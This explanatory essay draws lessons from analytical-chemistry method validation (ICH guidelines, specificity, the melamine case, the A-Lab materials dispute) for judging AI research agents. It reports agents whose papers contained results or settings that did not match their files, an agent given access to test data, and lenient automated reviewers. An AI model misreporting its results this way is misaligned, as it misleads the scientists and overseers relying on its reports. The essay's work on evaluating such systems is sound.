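# What analytical chemistry method validation could teach the evaluation of AI-automated science

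## Method validation in chemistry and research by AI agents

Analytical method validation is a planned study in which a laboratory shows that a measurement method is fit for its intended purpose. Drug regulators require it of companies that sell medicines. Before stating how much drug or impurity a tablet contains, a company must supply evidence that its method of measuring that amount works.

AI research agents are much newer. They are systems built on a language model that plan, run and report research with little human help, and by 2026 they were producing whole papers. Like the regulator, a reader of such a paper receives a result whose worth depends on a process they did not see.

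### From a tablet to a number

A quality-control laboratory wants to know how much of a drug the tablets in a batch actually contain. The label declares 50 mg per tablet. Laboratories usually measure this with high-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC). The analyte is the substance being measured, in this case the drug. The matrix is everything else in the tablet, including fillers, coating and traces of breakdown products. The analytical procedure is the set of written steps that lead from sample to result.

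The analyst weighs twenty tablets, grinds them, and takes an amount of powder equal to the average weight of a tablet. The analyst shakes the powder in 100 mL of solvent until the drug dissolves, then filters out the solids. If the label is right, the liquid now contains 0.5 mg of drug per millilitre. The instrument injects a few microlitres of this liquid into a stream of solvent, which a pump pushes through a steel column packed with fine particles. Different substances cling to the particles more or less strongly, so they leave the column at different times. A detector at the exit, typically one that measures how much ultraviolet light the liquid absorbs, records a peak for each substance. The area under the drug's peak increases with the amount of drug.

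An area is not yet a mass. To convert one into the other the analyst needs a calibration, a relation between signal and concentration that comes from measuring known samples. These are solutions of a reference material, a stock of the drug whose purity somebody has already established. Five solutions between 0.40 and 0.60 mg/mL would cover 80% to 120% of the expected concentration. A straight line through the five results has the form

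A = S·c + b

where A is the peak area, c the concentration, S the slope and b the intercept. For the tablet solution the analyst turns this round: c = (A − b)/S. Suppose the answer is 0.492 mg/mL. Multiplied by 100 mL, that makes 49.2 mg per tablet, or 98.4% of what the label declares. If the procedure prescribes two separate preparations and their mean, the mean is what the laboratory reports.

The laboratory could also get 98.4% if something had gone wrong. A breakdown product that leaves the column together with the drug adds its own area to the peak. Drug that stays stuck in the powder never reaches the instrument. A reference material less pure than its certificate claims inflates every result. Repeating the analysis would not help much, since the same error would probably recur. So the laboratory tests the procedure on samples of known composition before relying on it for unknown ones.

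### What the guideline asks for

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) brings drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry together to agree on common technical requirements. Its guideline on method validation is *Validation of Analytical Procedures* (2023), usually called Q2(R2). ICH adopted it on 1 November 2023 as a complete revision of a guideline whose parts date from the 1990s. It took effect in the EU on 14 June 2024, according to the European Medicines Agency's page *ICH Q2(R2) Validation of analytical procedures*. The guideline covers the tests used to decide whether a batch can be sold and whether it remains stable in storage. A company may depart from it with a good scientific justification.

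Before the study, the laboratory writes a protocol that states the intended purpose of the procedure, the performance characteristics under test, and an acceptance criterion for each, which is a numerical limit that the result must meet. For the tablet, the criterion might be that the procedure recovers, on average, between 98% and 102% of a known amount of drug added to the fillers. Because the limit is set in advance, a laboratory that finds 96.5% cannot then lower it to 96%. ICH also calls for the study to use the same number of repeat measurements as routine work, unless the laboratory can justify another number. Otherwise the study could validate a more careful procedure than the one in daily use.

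Which tests the laboratory runs depends on what kind of statement the result will make. In simplified form, the guideline's scheme looks like this:

| Type of measurement | Specificity | Calibration | Lowest usable amount | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: is this the drug? | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Impurity, limit test: is it below the limit? | yes | – | detection limit | – | – |
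| Impurity, quantitative: how much is there? | yes | yes | quantitation limit | yes | yes |
| Assay: how much drug is there? | yes | yes | – | yes | yes |

Specificity here means the ability to measure the target without interference from other things present, not the true-negative rate, as it does in medical statistics. Accuracy is closeness to an accepted reference value, and precision is agreement among repeated results. The detection limit is the smallest amount the procedure can detect, and the quantitation limit is the smallest amount it can measure acceptably well.

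The gaps in the table reflect what each test is for. An identity test gives a yes or no result, so there is no quantity whose accuracy could be assessed. A limit test must detect the impurity at the relevant level but need not measure its exact amount. An assay works near 100% of the declared content, so its lower limit hardly matters. Specificity appears in every row because a precise measurement is not useful if it measures the wrong substance. Where one procedure cannot distinguish two substances, ICH expects a second procedure to compensate. After a change to the product, the manufacturing process or the procedure, the laboratory may have to revalidate whichever characteristics the change could affect.

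### Validation, suitability and governance

Careful laboratories use three kinds of control, though outsiders tend to describe them all as "validated". Validation concerns the procedure. A system suitability test checks the measuring system each time the analyst uses it, for instance by confirming that a known solution still gives well-separated peaks. Governance covers how the work is conducted, including who planned it, who answered for it, which records exist and who audited them. For non-clinical safety studies, governance is a legal requirement known as good laboratory practice (GLP). A related set of rules, good manufacturing practice, covers the testing of batches for sale.

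Each control catches faults that the others miss. If the column has worn out since the validation study, the suitability test should show it. But an analyst with a validated procedure and a working instrument may still inject the same solution six times and record only the result they like best. Only an auditor who checked the instrument's log would discover that selection. Records can also be complete when the result they document is wrong, so a full log of an AI agent's actions can easily be mistaken for evidence that its research method was sound.

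### What an AI research agent does

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces automated discovery to DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred molecular structures from mass spectra. King's robot Adam later formed hypotheses about yeast genes, tested them in physical experiments and revised them based on the data. Language models have greatly widened the range of subjects that automated systems can study, but many of the new systems only write and run code and analyse data, without handling physical samples.

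*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an autonomous research agent only if the system, not a person, chooses the next action within at least one stage of research. Many current systems cover nearly all the stages. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the company Sakana AI that works roughly as follows.

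1. A researcher writes a brief. Agents turn it into a task with a starting program, a program that scores candidate solutions and, optionally, a second scoring program for the final evaluation. A language-model judge checks that the two scoring programs are independent and use separate data.
2. Several workers search in parallel. In each cycle one agent, barred from running experiments, writes down a falsifiable hypothesis, a plan and a rubric, which is a list of checkable requirements. Another agent then writes and runs the code. A new program replaces the worker's best one only if it is correct and scores higher.
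3. The system takes the winning program and runs comparisons, including ablations, which undo one innovation at a time to see how much it contributed.
4. A writer agent drafts the paper along with a map from claims to source files. An audit agent reads a protected copy of the workspace and flags numbers or conclusions that go beyond the evidence, and the writer revises.

This pipeline produced an optimisation method that matched or beat CMA-ES, a well-established algorithm, on five of seven simulated control tasks not used in training.

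*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) gives the human scientist a larger role. The Stanford system works in rounds. Between rounds, the scientist picks, edits or replaces the next hypothesis, which the agents then investigate on their own. The system stores every query, report and code version, and separate audit agents can trace a claim through these records or re-run an analysis. In one project, this revealed that the system had access to test data while developing a model, so the team returned to an earlier state, removed that access and repeated the work. The system can also run without steering, and in that mode it built a classifier of variable stars with a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for each class) of 86.2%, compared with 83.6% for a model that used expert-designed features.

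### Four ways of judging the output

Both systems include checks, but the agent's developers built them, so an outsider still needs a checker. A checker is whatever judges an agent's work, whether an expert, a program or another model. Published evaluations mostly use one of four methods.

The cheapest way to evaluate a research agent is to have a language model, called the judge, grade its output against a rubric. Evaluators list what a good answer to the research problem must contain, and the judge marks each item as met or unmet. *Into the Unknown* (2026) is a benchmark of this kind. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), which re-analysed all 540 of the benchmark's released judgments, reports that the benchmark covers nine agents and fifteen open research problems. The marks depend heavily on what the judge is shown. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang,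 Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a figure from AstaBench, a suite of research tasks whose judge reads the code and other output files as well as the paper. In 16% of the assessments, the paper appeared to meet the criterion but the code or files contradicted it. A judge that saw only the paper would presumably have passed most of those. The AstaBench judge also makes mistakes, and a human check of 50 of its scores found 92% correct.

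Peer review instead tests whether a paper would satisfy the scientists who normally decide on publication. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, submitted three papers by an earlier Sakana system, The AI Scientist, to a workshop at a machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which. One of the three scored above the average acceptance threshold, but the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team had picked the most promising outputs by hand at each stage. The team also built an automated reviewer. On conference papers from 2025, its balanced accuracy in predicting the real decisions was 66%, the same as for human reviewers in an earlier experiment. Unlike the human reviewers, it erred towards acceptance, and would have accepted 52% of the papers that the conference rejected, compared with 17%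 for humans. This is some reason for caution about the results in *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), where automated reviewers gave the system's papers higher average ratings than human papers, though these were different reviewers and may be stricter.

Reproduction checks work by running it again instead of relying on opinion. Nam and colleagues re-ran the released code to confirm each reported number, compared the written methods with the programs, and looked up all 1,814 references and found no invented ones. *Beyond the Text* (2026) introduces ReAgent, a tool that automates a similar comparison by inspecting the code behind a paper's claims and then running it. A successful re-run shows that the code produces the reported number, but not that the code was a fair test of the claim. Similarly, if a peak includes a breakdown product, a second injection from the same vial gives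 the same peak with the breakdown product still in it.

The remaining method is to split a report into single statements and have experts determine whether each is true. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Kosmos*, a paper on the data-analysis agent of the same name. They drew 102 statements from three reports, and experts tried to confirm or refute each one through their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the agent's code or citations. The experts found 79.4% of the statements accurate. The rate was 85.5% for statements from data analysis, 82.1% for those from the literature, and 57.9% for those that interpreted the two together. Of the four methods, this is the closest to a chemist's accuracy test, because each verdict rests on an independent determination. The sample is small, though, and the published percentages imply that the 57.9% comes from 11 correct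 statements out of 19. The developers also chose the three reports, which they considered representative.

Ding and colleagues examined what a reader can check from the public record of 24 systems and found what they call a verification gap. Twenty systems (83%) release their code, but only nine (38%) release the random seeds or execution traces that would let someone reproduce a particular run. Nine report any method for checking that an idea is new, and 16 disclose how they selected the results they present. Nine systems feed results back into the next step of the research, but an outside measurement determines that step in only one of them, a materials platform that predates language-model agents.

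These rates should be read with some care, because one person did the main coding. A second coder, working from abstracts, agreed on released artefacts in 90% of cases but on novelty checks and result selection in only 60%. Nobody tested whether the released code runs. The search closed in June 2026, before the appearance of newer systems from Sakana and Stanford that are designed around record-keeping. Still, an analytical chemist would find the pattern odd. Released code corresponds roughly to the written procedure, and the agents' traces correspond roughly to the raw chromatograms. A regulator expects both, along with a study showing that the procedure gives right answers on samples of known composition. It is unclear how much of that practice can be applied to research by AI agents, where an open question takes the place of the sample and there is often no reference material to check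 the answer against.

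## Intended purpose: what is validated and against which criteria

A measurement procedure is fit for purpose if its results are good enough for the decision based on them. A laboratory therefore has to write down the decision, and how much error that decision can tolerate, before it designs a validation study. Drug companies call this document an analytical target profile, a term defined in EMA's *ICH Q14 Guideline on analytical procedure development* (2023), the companion to the validation guideline. The profile states what the procedure must measure, over what range, with how much error, and for which decision. It need not name a technique. According to *Using the Analytical Target Profile to Drive the Analytical Method Lifecycle*, the profile's criteria specify the largest uncertainty a result can have while still leaving acceptable confidence in the decision.

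The guideline's annex uses an invented drug, sakuratinib maleate, as an example. The drug substance may contain six unwanted stereoisomers, which are molecules with the same atoms and bonds as the drug but a different arrangement in space. The manufacturer may release a batch only if its stereoisomeric purity is at least 99.0%. Five of the isomers may each make up at most 0.1% of the substance, and the sixth at most 0.5%. For the five, the profile requires the procedure to recover on average between 80% and 120% of a known added amount. This range is much wider than the 98% to 102% in the tablet example, but a 20% error in 0.1% is only 0.02 percentage points, too little to matter for the release decision. For the sixth isomer, the range is narrower, at 90% to 110%.

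With an error of 20%, the tablet assay would be useless, because the laboratory could not tell a full-strength tablet from one at 80%. A procedure is therefore valid only for a particular purpose, and even a small change of purpose can invalidate the evidence. The laboratory calibrated the tablet procedure from 80% to 120% of the declared content, the range ICH recommends for an assay. For content uniformity, a test of how much individual tablets differ, ICH recommends 70% to 130%. To use the procedure for this test, the same analyst with the same column would have to extend the calibration to between 0.35 and 0.65 mg/mL and show that the results are still accurate over the wider range.

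The profile can also outlast the technique. In the annex, the manufacturer of sakuratinib later replaces its liquid chromatography with a more environmentally friendly method, and the new method has to meet the old profile. This seems useful for AI agents, whose underlying models change several times a year. The criteria would be set for the task, and each new model would have to meet them.

A score for an AI agent is hard to interpret unless evaluators state what decision it will inform. The 79.4% accuracy of Kosmos's sampled statements may be ample for a biologist looking for ideas to test, but far too low for one who wants to cite the statements without checking them.

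### The agent, the checker and the finding

In chemistry it is clear what the laboratory validates. In AI research, three different things could play the part of the procedure.

The agent is the obvious thing to validate, since it turns a question and some data into a finding. Evaluators would give it many questions with known answers and count how often it is right. That rate would apply to later runs of the same version on similar questions, but a reader could not use it to identify which findings in a particular report are wrong.

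*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) evaluates the agent, though against a different criterion. It compares 456 agent runs with the research decisions in 152 human papers selected for talks at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents frequently failed to recover the key decisions. But a decision that differs from the paper's is not always worse, so the comparison measures how closely the agents' decisions resemble good human research, not whether they are correct.

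Evaluators could instead validate the checker. The agent's paper is then the sample, and its correctness is the quantity the checker measures. Evaluators would give the checker findings already known to be right or wrong and count how many of each it passes. Anyone could then use the checker on any agent's work, as long as the findings resemble those used to validate it.

A scientist can instead validate a single finding, for instance by repeating the experiment. This establishes that one claim but is little evidence about the agent's next claim, so validation must be repeated for each new claim.

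A short calculation shows how the agent and the checker depend on each other. Let p be the share of an agent's findings that are right. Let s be the share of right findings that the checker passes, and f the share of wrong findings that it passes. Among the findings that pass, the share that are right is

p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

If f is zero, this share is 1 for any agent that is ever right. Even an agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would be good enough, provided there is money to run the other 999. If f is as large as s, the checker adds nothing, and the share equals the agent's own success rate.

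### Proof checkers as the limiting case

Mathematics comes close to f = 0. A mathematician can write a statement and its proof in the language Lean, and a small program called the kernel can check the proof step by step. As Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on 20 November 2026. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any referee could read. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks.

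Nobody needed to know how often Claude gets proofs wrong, how many attempts had failed before this one, or whether the agent had been careless. Other projects rely on the same arrangement. OpenAI formulated its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, fully in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Lean's website describes a library of formal mathematics called Tau Ceti, for which AI contributors both write and review the code while the kernel checks the proofs.

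Validating the agent becomes almost unnecessary here, but some human checking is still needed. The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that this statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. If the definition of the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about, were slightly wrong, Lean would correctly certify a proof of something else. Someone also has to check that the proof assumes no extra axioms.

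*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis that was added to Mathlib, Lean's shared library, before any proof existed. The paper also uses the library's definitions to prove a known result, Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. This is somewhat like testing a method on a sample of known composition, because wrong definitions would probably have made the known theorem hard to prove. A person can then check whether a proof addresses the intended question by reading one short statement.

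Empirical findings have no checker of this kind. The claim that a gene drives a disease, for example, does not follow from axioms. A program can confirm the arithmetic behind the claim but cannot confirm from the numbers alone that a hospital stored the diseased and healthy tissue in the same way. For such claims f is above zero, so it matters how large f is and whether anyone has measured it.

### Are the usual checkers validated?

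Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, tested one common kind of checker, an automated reviewer that reads only the manuscript. They ran the Stanford Agentic Reviewer on 200 human papers submitted to ICLR in 2025, half accepted and half rejected. On a ten-point scale, human reviewers had scored the accepted papers an average of 1.52 points higher than the rejected ones. The automated reviewer scored them only 0.25 points higher. It gives no verdict, so the team read each review and judged whether it amounted to acceptance. They counted 76% of the papers ICLR had accepted, and 52% of those ICLR had rejected, as accepted by the automated reviewer.

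These figures can be put into the formula above by treating ICLR's decision as the truth. The conference accepts about 32% of submissions, and a favourable automated review would raise the chance that a paper is among those accepted from 32% to 41%. The automated reviewer is therefore a weak filter, though it may be somewhat better or worse than this at recognising good research, because ICLR's decisions are only a rough guide to quality.

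The team then had three general-purpose coding agents write 117 papers across 13 areas of computer science, at about $9 each, and scored them with the same reviewer. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45 points, slightly above the 5.42 estimated for the average human submission. Reviewers who could also inspect the code and logs scored all three agents' papers lower, by 0.42 to 0.86 points. The team's own inspection found results or settings that did not match the underlying files in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. The team concluded that none of the 117 papers would meet the standard of a top venue.

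For two of the agents, the manuscript-only reviewer preferred papers in fields that need graphics processors, such as computer vision, while the reviewers with access to the files scored those fields lower. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that agents can write more polished papers in these well-established fields, although the experiments are harder to run correctly.

The reviewers with file access were the same three agents, and nobody has validated them either. They never scored human papers, so their lower marks have no human baseline, and the team believes these reviewers are also too generous. A language-model judge's verdicts can also vary from one run to the next. The agents used models from early 2026, so the fabrication rates may be out of date. The weakness of the manuscript-only reviewer is likely to last longer, because a reviewer without the files cannot compare the paper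 with them.

Benchmarks, another common checker, raise the question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. These judgments are partly subjective. When two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

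One of their examples would be familiar to an analytical chemist. Some benchmarks reuse questions from a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, so the questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score would not predict how a model handles larger numbers. In terms of the target profile, users draw conclusions about a range that the benchmark doesn't cover.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for the problem in scores from 56 benchmarks and 53 models. If reasoning and knowledge are distinct abilities and the benchmarks capture them, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. Often they did not. The ranking on BBQ-accuracy, a measure of social bias, was closer to the rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks.

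A more innocent explanation for this result, at least for abilities, is that models that are good at one thing tend to be good at most things. A chemist would face the same difficulty if two substances always occurred in the same ratio, because no correlation could show which one produced the signal. The chemist could prepare samples with different ratios, but it is much harder to build a language model that reasons well and knows little. The result does show that a test's label is weak evidence of what the test measures, but it doesn't directly show that the tests for research agents are poor, because all 56 benchmarks consist of single-turn tasks.

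### Validating an agent for one context of use

Drug regulators start from how a company intends to use a model. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*. Under the draft, which does not cover drug discovery, a company first states the question that the model will help to answer. It then defines the context of use, meaning the model's specific role and scope in answering that question. The company plans its evidence to match the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision, relative to other evidence, and on how serious a wrong decision would be. In 2026 the FDA and the EMA published joint principles for AI in drug development, which also tie validation effort to the context of use.

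*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents with a four-layer framework. The team works mainly at the drug company AstraZeneca, the clinical-research company IQVIA and the chipmaker NVIDIA.

1. *Frame*: the company writes down the users, the permitted data, the decisions affected and the forbidden actions, and rates the risk.
2. *Establish*: it puts eight kinds of control in place, such as limits on the agent's tools, logs of its behaviour and rules for changes.
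3. *Validate*: testers examine how the agent plans, uses tools, retrieves information, coordinates with other agents and interacts with people. They look at the steps as well as the answer, because a plausible answer can rest on the wrong data.
4. *Document*: the company assembles ten categories of evidence, in more detail where the risk is higher.

The risk rating begins with a ladder of ten levels of autonomy. An agent that only retrieves text is at level 1, one that makes recommendations at level 5, one that plans and carries out steps towards a goal at level 8, and one that updates its own decision rules at level 10. The company then multiplies:

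R = A × M(reversibility) × M(transparency) × M(patient impact)

Here A is the level on the ladder. Each multiplier is 1 in the safest case. The first two rise to 1.5, and patient impact rises to 3. A score below 5 is low risk, 5 to under 10 is moderate, 10 to under 20 is high, 20 to 35 is very high, and above 35 is critical. Uses that could affect patients directly also have a minimum category, whatever the score. An AstraZeneca agent that analyses epidemiological data scores 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10, the threshold for high risk. A system that evaluates alternative clinical trial designs scores 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 30.4, which is very high.

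The framework draws on 113 sources, 72 of them peer-reviewed, and on 30- to 45-minute interviews with 18 experts. This evidence reasonably supports the list of things to examine but not the numbers, which Burugupalli and colleagues call illustrative. When they moved the multipliers closer together, three of their four example uses fell by one risk category. Only five of the 113 sources identified approval gates and limits on autonomy as a validation challenge, even though autonomy sets the base score.

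No one has tested whether two assessors would put the same agent in the same category. The team plans to measure this in a 12-to-18-month study of three to five agents. Until then, VITAL is closer to a well-organised protocol template than to a validated method. It requires each company to choose its own acceptance criteria before testing begins, so a company would still have to write its own target profile.

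### A target profile for a gene-screening agent

Suppose a drug company wants an agent to screen gene-expression data, which record how active each gene is in a tissue sample. The agent compares diseased with healthy tissue, reads the literature and proposes 20 genes that a drug might act on. The company then suppresses each gene in diseased cells and checks whether a marker of the disease improves. All numbers below are invented to show how criteria can follow from a decision.

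Each laboratory test costs $20,000, so testing a list of 20 genes costs the company $400,000. A confirmed gene is worth $100,000 to the company at this stage. Testing a gene pays if its chance of confirmation is above 20%, because 20% of $100,000 is $20,000. The company sets the requirement at 30% to leave a margin.

| Element | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | List 20 genes for laboratory tests | The laboratory can test 20 genes per quarter |
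| Decision | Whether to spend $400,000 on the tests | The cost sets the tolerable error |
| Range | Whole-tissue data from 20 to 500 people per group | The company's own studies fall within this range |
| Accuracy | At least 30% of listed genes confirmed, with the 95% confidence interval entirely above 20% | Below 20% the tests lose money |
| Specificity | No list in at least 95 of 100 runs on data with shuffled "diseased" and "healthy" labels | A list drawn from noise would waste the whole budget |
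| Precision | Two runs on the same data share at least 15 of 20 genes | Five differing genes already put $100,000 at the mercy of chance |

The accuracy requirement also determines the size of the validation study. If the laboratory confirms six genes from a single list of 20, the rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%, so the agent might well be losing money. If it confirms 24 of the 80 genes on four lists, the interval runs from 20.3% to about 41%, and the agent just passes. At a rate of 30%, the study therefore needs at least four lists, preferably from different datasets. It may need more, because this calculation treats the genes as independent, and genes on the same list often belong to the same biological pathway.

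An agent that is wrong about 70% of the genes it proposes can pass only because a laboratory test follows each proposal. As with Lean, a good later check lowers the standard the agent has to meet, although here each check costs $20,000. If the company skipped the tests and committed $5 million to the top-ranked gene, the same agent with the same validation data would be unfit for that purpose.

The FDA's draft excludes drug discovery, so it would not apply to this agent. Under VITAL, the agent would probably start at level 8, with outputs that are transparent and easy to reverse. An assessor who saw no plausible effect on patients would score it 8, which is moderate risk. A colleague who thought the choice of target might affect patients indirectly would score it 10, which is high risk, and would ask for considerably more evidence.

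## Specificity: telling the effect sought from things that resemble it

The agent in the gene-screening example might list 20 genes that do differ between the diseased and healthy samples, and the list could still be worthless. If the hospital froze the healthy tissue an hour later than the diseased tissue, some genes would differ only because of the delay. Chemists treat this as a problem of specificity. A bigger study with the same fault would make the agent more confident about the same genes.

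ICH usually keeps "specificity" for the ideal state, in which nothing interferes with the measurement, and uses "selectivity" for how close a real procedure comes to it. If a procedure is only selective, the laboratory has to keep the interference small enough for the intended purpose.

In medical statistics, the true-negative rate is the share of people without a condition who test negative. It is an average over the people in the study. Suppose a pregnancy test also reacts to luteinising hormone, which is chemically similar to the hormone it should detect. If few women in the study were near ovulation, when luteinising hormone peaks, the test could be negative for 99% of those who were not pregnant and still mislead most women who use it at that time of the month. A chemist would want to know both the rate and which substance interferes.

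### How a laboratory shows specificity

The simplest test is to analyze a sample without the analyte. For the tablet assay, the analyst makes tablets from the fillers and coating alone, takes them through the whole procedure, and looks for a peak where the drug's would be. This test is stricter than a reagent blank, which according to the Government of Canada's *Determination of Melamine in Various Milk-Containing Products* contains no matrix but is processed like other samples. A reagent blank reveals contamination picked up during processing, but not a filler that gives a signal like the drug's.

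The laboratory also tests substances that resemble the analyte. An identity test must give a negative result for materials with a similar structure, and the laboratory chooses these materials by judging which could plausibly interfere. For an assay, the analyst can add impurities to the product and check that the measured drug content stays the same.

Some of the most likely interfering substances form when the drug breaks down. Laboratories therefore test the assay on tablets they have deliberately degraded, for example with heat, light or acid, or on tablets that have aged in storage. An assay that can't distinguish these substances from the drug may still read 100% for a tablet that has lost 10% of its drug.

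Finally, the laboratory can compare its results with those of an orthogonal procedure, a second procedure that ideally uses a different measurement principle. ICH recommends this when the laboratory can't obtain the impurities. The comparison doesn't require guessing every interfering substance in advance, because a substance that interferes with one principle often doesn't affect the other.

### Nitrogen that was not protein

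The Kjeldahl test, a standard way of measuring protein in food, shows what can happen when the guess is wrong. The analyst digests the food in hot sulphuric acid, which turns the nitrogen in protein into ammonium, and then measures the nitrogen. Milk protein is about 15.7% nitrogen, so the analyst multiplies:

protein = 6.38 × nitrogen

The best factor for converting nitrogen to protein in a given food is open to debate, and FAO and WHO, the UN agencies for food and health, convened experts in 2019 to review the factors for milk and soy ingredients in infant formula. But no factor can correct for nitrogen that comes from sources other than protein. One gram of melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics, contains 0.666 g of nitrogen, which the calculation converts into about 4.2 g of milk protein, although melamine contains no protein. The Dumas test, which also measures nitrogen, has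 the same weakness, according to *Toxicity and Risks of Melamine in Public Health*.

The World Health Organization has confirmed that people have illegally added melamine to infant formula and milk powder to raise the apparent protein content (UN News, *UN food standards body sets new regulations to help improve consumer health*, 2012). In China in 2008, contaminated milk products made nearly 300,000 babies ill and killed at least six (AP, *UN Food Safety Meeting Sets Melamine Limit*).

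A validation study on unadulterated milk would have found the Kjeldahl test accurate and precise, because almost all the nitrogen in such milk comes from protein. The test became misleading once sellers had a reason to raise the reading without adding protein. Suppliers of the blood thinner heparin also had a reason to raise a test reading artificially. An orthogonal procedure, such as one that separates the compounds in milk before measuring them, would have helped. An AI agent can create a similar problem without intending to deceive. If it tries many analyses and keeps those that give a strong result, it will tend to select whatever raises the result, including things other than the effect sought.

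### The dispute over A-Lab's new materials

A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its robots mix powders, heat them and record how the product scatters X-rays. Software checks the scattering pattern for the intended compound and adjusts the recipe if it has not formed. In November 2023 its developers reported in *Nature* that 17 days of operation had produced "41 novel compounds from a set of 58 targets" (abstract as reproduced by the literature service QxMD). The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of known and computed crystal structures. The developers counted a target as new if the main catalogue of known inorganic crystals did not contain it.

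A crystalline powder scatters X-rays into peaks. Their angles depend on the spacing of the atoms, and their heights depend on which atoms occupy which positions. To identify a product, the software fits a calculated pattern for the proposed structure to the measured one, a technique called Rietveld refinement. A good fit shows that the proposed structure could have produced the pattern, but a different structure might have produced it too.

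Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, argued that this had happened on a large scale. In many real crystals, two metals share the same set of positions at random. The Materials Project contains no such disordered structures, so its predictions give each metal its own positions. A crystal ordered this way would often count as a new compound, but only if the metals really are ordered.

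The critics examined the 36 products that A-Lab's team had classed as full successes and found at least one of four errors in 35 of them:

| Error | Products affected |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| A disordered version is already known, and nothing shows that the product is ordered | 24 |
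| The compound itself was already known | 3 |

They concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. One of their examples is Mg₃NiO₄, which A-Lab made with some human help. In the predicted structure, magnesium and nickel occupy separate positions, which would produce an extra peak at about 21.1°, but the measured pattern has no such peak. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide also form a series of disordered mixtures, in which the repeat distance of the crystal changes steadily with composition. This distance is 4.214 Å for pure magnesium oxide, 4.172 Å for pure nickel oxide and 4.203 Å for A-Lab's product. The product is therefore about a quarter of the way towards nickel oxide, where a disordered mixture made from this recipe should be.

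X-rays could hardly have shown whether another product, an oxide of lead, tin and antimony, was ordered or disordered. Tin and antimony have almost the same number of electrons and scatter X-rays almost equally, so the two structures give nearly identical patterns. The disordered version has been in the literature since the 1980s.

Leeman and colleagues' main criticism of A-Lab's method is that its software tested only whether the target compound could explain the diffraction pattern, and not whether known compounds, leftover ingredients or a mixture of them could explain it equally well. ICH asks for the same kind of check in identity tests, which should be tried on substances closely related to the target.

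Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, had replied to early criticism in December 2023. Chemistry World (2024) reported that he supplied further data to support the syntheses and said that a human could certainly do a better refinement, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist not involved in the dispute, thought the approach deserved high-level publication but agreed that the software had failed to allow for metals mixing on the same site.

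The developers later published a correction, which *jiritsuteki kagaku hakken no jidai* (2026), a Japanese book on autonomous discovery, dates to 19 January 2026. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and they changed the wording. They also re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand. Reviewers assessed this new analysis, which confirmed the platform's conclusion for 36 of 40 reported successes (not the same 36 that the critics had examined) and left four inconclusive. They removed one further compound because the training data had included it by mistake. The success rate fell from 41 of 58 (71%) to 36 of 57 (63%).

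The correction largely concedes the critics' point about novelty. The disagreement about what A-Lab made is harder to resolve. Experts who re-read the same diffraction patterns are better analysts using the same measurement principle. They can correct a poor fit, but they can't distinguish two structures whose patterns are nearly identical. That would require an orthogonal procedure, perhaps neutron diffraction, which doesn't depend on the number of electrons.

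Novelty checks for AI-generated ideas can also reject a new idea as already done. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) measured this on ideas that researchers carried out only later. The check built into the first version of The AI Scientist wrongly rejected 39% to 52% of them, depending on how the ideas were labelled, while the paper's own checker rejected 1.3% to 1.5%.

### Blanks for research agents

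Each of the laboratory's tests has a counterpart that an evaluator could run on an agent.

| In the laboratory | For a research agent | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Tablet without the drug | Data without the effect in question | The agent reports an effect |
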